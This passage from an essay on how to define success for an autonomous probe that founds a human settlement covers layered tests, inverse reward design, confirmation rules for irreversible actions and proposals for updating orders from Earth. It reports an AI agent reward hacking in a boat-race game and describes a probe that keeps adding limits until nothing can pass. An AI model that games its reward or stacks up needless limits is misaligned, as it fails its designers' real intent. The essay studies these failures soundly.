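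Designers could limit the damage by letting the probe tighten the list on its own but loosen it only with Earth's agreement. A new list $T'$ is tighter if $T'(x)\le T(x)$ for every $x$, meaning it accepts nothing the old list rejected. The probe could then add a limit for the poison immediately, but would have to wait 24 years for permission to accept the thin air. However, it might keep adding limits after each apparent danger until no place could pass.

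### Requiring both tests

If an outcome must pass both tests, the success condition is $S(x)=T(x)\,J(x)$. Suppose that the list wrongly accepts 10% of bad outcomes and wrongly rejects 15% of good ones, and that human judgement wrongly accepts 20% and wrongly rejects 10%. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the combined error rates are

$$0.10\times0.20=0.02\qquad\qquad 1-(0.85\times0.90)=0.235$$

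False acceptances fall to 2%, but false rejections rise to 23.5%, more than with either test alone. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 plans, of which 100 are good:

| Test | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 85 | 90 | 49% |
| Human judgement | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Both | 76.5 | 18 | 81% |

That trade-off is attractive for a probe with many plans to choose from, but much less so for a probe with only one good plan, because it has nearly a one in four chance of rejecting that plan.

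The 2% also assumes that the two tests are independent, so a bad plan that passes the list is just as likely to pass the human judgement as any other bad plan. Without independence, the combined rate of false acceptance could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. At 10%, the judges would approve every bad plan that passes the list.

A single shared blind spot can do most of this damage. Imagine that 8% of bad plans have a fault that the probe's instruments can't detect, so that they pass both tests. To keep the same totals, the list accepts another 2% of bad plans and the judges another 12%. If those remaining mistakes are independent, the combined rate is

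$$0.08+\frac{0.02\times0.12}{0.92}\approx0.083$$

This is about four times the original 2%.

Designers would struggle to keep the physical checks and the judges from missing the same problems. The judges, whether real or simulated, would learn about the settlement from the same instruments that check the list of physical limits. People who forgot to list dust might also leave it out of the descriptions that the judges read. Judges might also be less critical once they heard that a plan had met every physical limit. Separate teams with separate sensors would help, especially if the team that modelled people's judgement never saw the list.

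The probe's own search for a plan can also produce bad plans that pass both tests. On these figures, one bad plan in 50 passes, so a probe that generates thousands of plans will find many of these.

### Fewer and looser limits

Tight thresholds cause many of the false rejections. Özkural warns that a probe instructed to orbit the target star at "1.0 AU +/- 10m", a tolerance of about one part in 15 billion, could fail to meet that goal. It could also behave badly because meeting the goal was too difficult or required too many resources.

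Özkural's rules for writing goals are meant to avoid this. Designers should give the probe physical constraints that it can check with sensors, such as limits on where it goes and how much energy it uses. They should state the goal itself generally, but precisely enough to make their intent clear to the probe. They should avoid open-ended goals, such as maximising the probe's own lifetime, which would probably lead it to save its resources and stop doing experiments. They can also set priorities, so that a probe with a damaged engine flies past the star instead of orbiting it.

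For a settlement, these rules suggest using a short list of limits that hardly anyone disputes, such as air pressure above 47 mmHg, and leaving the rest to human judgement. Suppose a looser list wrongly rejected only 2% of good outcomes but wrongly accepted 40% of bad ones. Combined with the same judges, and assuming independent mistakes, it would give 11.8% false rejections and 8% false acceptances. The designers would lose half as many good outcomes but accept four times as many bad ones, possibly including the thin-air planet.

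Under the rule against open-ended goals, "at least 110 settlers" is a better target than "as many settlers as possible". Özkural's sample mission doesn't follow this rule very strictly, since its objective is to maximise the true information that the probe sends home, and only separate limits on time, energy and resources bound that objective. Another constraint forbids the probe to interfere with any intelligent agents it encounters. That makes sense for a science mission, but a Founder has to bring up children, so it couldn't apply this constraint to its own settlers.

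### Reading the list as evidence

A list of thresholds is also evidence of what its designers wanted. If they left out a poison because they had never thought of it, the omission doesn't show that they would tolerate it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this reasoning into a calculation. It assumes that designers have a true goal $w^*$ that they can't fully state, and that they write an approximate goal $\tilde w$ while picturing a particular environment $\tilde M$.

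Each goal is a set of weights on features, such as time spent on grass. If a route $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, its score is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The agent first works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ if it followed the written goal literally, and calculates the average features $\tilde\phi$ of that behaviour. It then assumes that designers tend to write goals that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

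$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

A higher $\beta$ means that the agent thinks its designers are better at writing goals. The agent then uses Bayes' theorem to reverse the reasoning and find how probable each possible true goal $w$ is, given the goal that the designers wrote:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

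$P(w)$ is what the agent believed before it read the written goal, and $\tilde Z(w)$ stops it from favouring goals that would give every behaviour a high score. Finally, the agent draws a sample of plausible goals $w_i$ and chooses the route whose worst score among them is highest:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in Lavaland, a simulated grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The written goal gave the robot 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. It left out lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. Since the designer's map had no lava, a goal that penalised lava severely would have fitted the evidence as well as one that ignored it. A robot that used inverse reward design therefore entered lava far less often than one that followed the written goal literally.

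The agent usually avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when a program labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could label lava as the target. A settlement probe should therefore keep its raw readings and not rely only on categories people chose before launch.

Inverse reward design can also help a robot avoid exploiting a faulty measurement. In another version of the experiment, two sensors always agreed on the designer's map, but on the test map one identified some squares as the target and the other identified them as grass. The robot that took its reward literally went to those squares, while the one that used inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors recognised.

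### What the designers had in mind

On the toxic-dust planet, the result depends on which environments the designers considered. Suppose that before reading the list, the probe thinks there is a 50% chance that they would object to the poison. If none of the planets they simulated contained it, they would have written the same list either way, so the chance stays at 50%. Let a good settlement score 1, a poisoned one −10 and frozen embryos 0. Going ahead then has an expected score of

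$$0.5\times1-0.5\times10=-4.5$$

The probe should leave the embryos frozen. But suppose the designers had simulated poisonous planets, and designers who objected to the poison would have left it off the list only 5% of the time. The omission is then good evidence that they don't object, so the chance that they do falls to $0.05/1.05\approx4.8\%$, and the expected score of going ahead rises to about 0.48. The probe therefore needs both the list and a record of which environments the designers considered.

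The method is better at preventing false acceptances than false rejections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the designers had imagined only ordinary air, the probe couldn't tell whether they had set a pressure minimum for its own sake or to guarantee enough oxygen. A probe that planned for the worst case would require both the minimum pressure and enough oxygen, so it would reject the thin-air planet. If the designers had imagined only planets, the probe might reject the orbiting habitat too.

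The true goal also has to be close to one the agent can consider. The 2017 method used only weighted sums of features, and a score that rises steadily with temperature can't rank 20 °C above both 0 °C and 40 °C. Designers would have to supply a suitable feature, such as the distance from a comfortable temperature. The method also assumes that errors follow a simple pattern, so it might not handle a bias that affected the whole list, such as setting every limit for adults.

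A direct extension, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), could help with the thin-air planet. It lets designers write a separate goal for each of several environments, then combines them into one that works more generally. Suppose the designers require 127 mmHg of inspired oxygen everywhere but write it as a minimum pressure for each environment. By NASA's formula, that minimum is about 87 kPa for ordinary air and 30.5 kPa for air that is 70% oxygen. The probe could infer from the two numbers that the designers cared about oxygen. The thin-air planet, at 33 kPa and 70% oxygen, would then pass.

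*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a related idea during training. It aims to make the agent learn less from situations where the written reward is probably much higher than the true one. For a probe, most of the difficulty is in identifying those situations.

Language models don't reliably infer the purpose of a score. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models from 2025 on simple grid games. The models were shown one score, while a hidden score measured what the designers wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini kept moving back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward. All four models did badly in a game that tested whether they could handle a changed layout. Training smaller models on the visible score widened the gap between the two scores.

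When Çağatan and Zhao told one model that its goal was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of a possible 45 or so. This supports stating the purpose alongside the numbers, although the model still fell well short of the maximum, and a better model scored 48 without being told the goal.

### How much a fixed goal must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general reason to distrust any goal that designers finish before launch. Under certain conditions, they prove how much information about the designers' true preferences a goal must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely:

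$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(v)\big)$$

$I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the amount of information the written goal $\hat r$ gives about the true goal $r^*$. The factor $1/p$ is large when an agent can rarely bring about any particular outcome, because designers must then specify many alternatives. The second factor, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows with the gap between $V^\dagger$, the lowest safe score, and $v$, roughly the score an agent would get by pursuing an arbitrary goal.

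If $p$ is one in a billion, $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.01, the goal needs about 2.3 billion bits. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so a person answering one question every second would take 74 years to supply them all.

Those inputs are invented, and the proof makes the strong assumption that learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. But someone who objects to arsenic in one valley will object to it in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that people value equally, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. The requirement applies to a model of people's preferences as much as to a list. As remedies, they suggest limiting the agent's capabilities or letting it keep learning what people want after it starts work.

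### Waiting for people to decide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected that agents would need to ask their designers follow-up questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its AI models should behave, shows how a present-day system can combine fixed limits, judgement and questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 version tells models to respect firm safety boundaries. Developers and users direct the models within limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models also need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

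OpenAI's Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under the Spec, the model may help people reflect, but it shouldn't act as if they had already made the decision it predicts. It must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the update, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. A chatbot can get an answer from its user in seconds, and OpenAI can rewrite the Spec next year, but a probe would have neither advantage.

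A confirmation rule makes the distinction between predicted and actual decisions strict. Let $R(a)=1$ if the probe could undo action $a$, and $C_t(a)=1$ if authorised people have approved it by time $t$. The probe may take the action only if

$$R(a)=1\quad\text{or}\quad C_t(a)=1$$

The probe could survey planets, test materials and build an empty habitat without permission. It would need permission to begin the births, because nobody can undo a birth. Only people on Earth could give that permission, since there would be no settlers yet.

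Waiting has risks too. If the probe has a 1% chance each year of breaking down permanently, it has about a 21% chance of doing so during a 24-year wait. Suppose that 5% of the plans that get this far are bad, and that Earth would correctly reject all of them. Let a good settlement score 1, no settlement 0 and a bad one $-L$. The expected scores are

$$\text{wait: }\ 0.786\times0.95\approx0.75\qquad\qquad\text{go ahead: }\ 0.95-0.05L$$

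Waiting is better if $L$ is more than about 4, so a probe that scored a poisoned settlement at −10 should wait. If the chance of a breakdown were higher, or the probe needed several rounds of questions, going ahead might be better.

The rule also needs a definition of "reversible", because even an empty building might contaminate the ground beneath it, and the probe can't recover the fuel it burns while waiting. Once there were children, the probe might have to seal off a burning room permanently without asking anyone, so the designers would also have to define the emergencies in which it could act without approval. The settlers could approve later steps, although the probe might have influenced their answers. Requiring confirmation therefore shifts part of the difficulty from defining success to defining which actions need approval and who can give it.

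### Orders that arrive later

Designers can write their criteria for success into the probe before launch, or require it to obey further orders from Earth. Storage space shouldn't affect the choice. A probe that carries enough technical knowledge to rebuild an industrial economy might hold exabytes of data, and a gigabyte of directives is a billionth of an exabyte.

Orders sent after launch would let people use what they had learned during the flight. Radio signals travel much faster than the probe, so on Özkural's figures people on Earth could send their latest definition of success 120 years after launch and have it arrive before the probe. This would greatly reduce the risk of founding a settlement on century-old ideas. If no orders came, the probe could leave the embryos frozen permanently or use a definition it had carried from the start, but that definition would have all the problems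 of being written in advance.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes updates of this kind on a much larger scale. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", powerful enough to stop anyone in the new colony from breaking a short universal code. The code would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering. "Legitimate authorities" could change the nightwatchman's policies, for example after a vote to add a prohibition or when someone discovered a new danger.

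The nightwatchman would otherwise let settlers govern themselves, so its code doesn't define a successful settlement. The tunnel town probably wouldn't break that code. But the nightwatchman's designers would face the same choice about how easily people on Earth could change a distant machine's instructions. Forethought warns that a code that was too broad and too hard to update could stop moral and social progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to update could let rogue actors get around it or alter it for their own purposes.

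Forethought also points out that identical nightwatchmen would share any bug. Different designs would make their failures more independent, but each extra design would raise the chance that at least one was flawed, and a single failure could be catastrophic. The problem is milder for a settlement probe that requires every test to pass, because a faulty extra test causes false rejections, not false acceptances.

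The proposal does not specify how people would choose the prohibitions. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. A probe that obeys later orders needs a similar guarantee that it will recognise the right people, and its designers have to decide before launch who those people are.

### Verdicts on the four test cases

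The table compares five definitions. "Thresholds alone" is a list of physical thresholds like NASA's. The fixed reference is the judgement of well-informed people at launch, and the moving reference is what the settlers report. "Both tests" requires an outcome to pass the list and the fixed reference. "Confirmation" requires Earth's agreement before the first birth. None of the five can prevent the births on the toxic-dust planet if nobody detects the poison.

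| Test case | Thresholds alone | Fixed reference | Moving reference | Both tests | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-dust planet | Wrongly accepts: the poison isn't on the list | Rightly rejects if the probe finds the poison: informed people would refuse | Rejects too late: settlers object only once they are ill | Rightly rejects if the probe finds the poison: the list passes it but people would refuse | Rightly rejects if the probe finds and reports the poison |
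| Thin-air planet | Wrongly rejects: the pressure is below the minimum | Rightly accepts: informed people know that there is enough oxygen | Rightly accepts: the settlers live well and say so | Wrongly rejects: people's approval can't override the list | Rightly accepts, after a 24-year wait |
| Orbiting habitat | Depends on the wording: accepts only if the limits apply wherever people live | Rightly accepts if people consider those born there, not whether they would move there themselves | Rightly accepts: the people aboard have a good home | Depends on the wording of the list, even if people approve | Rightly accepts, after a 24-year wait |
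| Contented colony | Depends on the list: rejects only if it covers what is wrong with the colony | Rightly rejects: people at launch would object to the conditions | Wrongly accepts: the settlers sincerely approve | Rightly rejects: people at launch would object even if the list passed it | Rightly prevents it if the probe honestly describes the planned conditions and upbringing |
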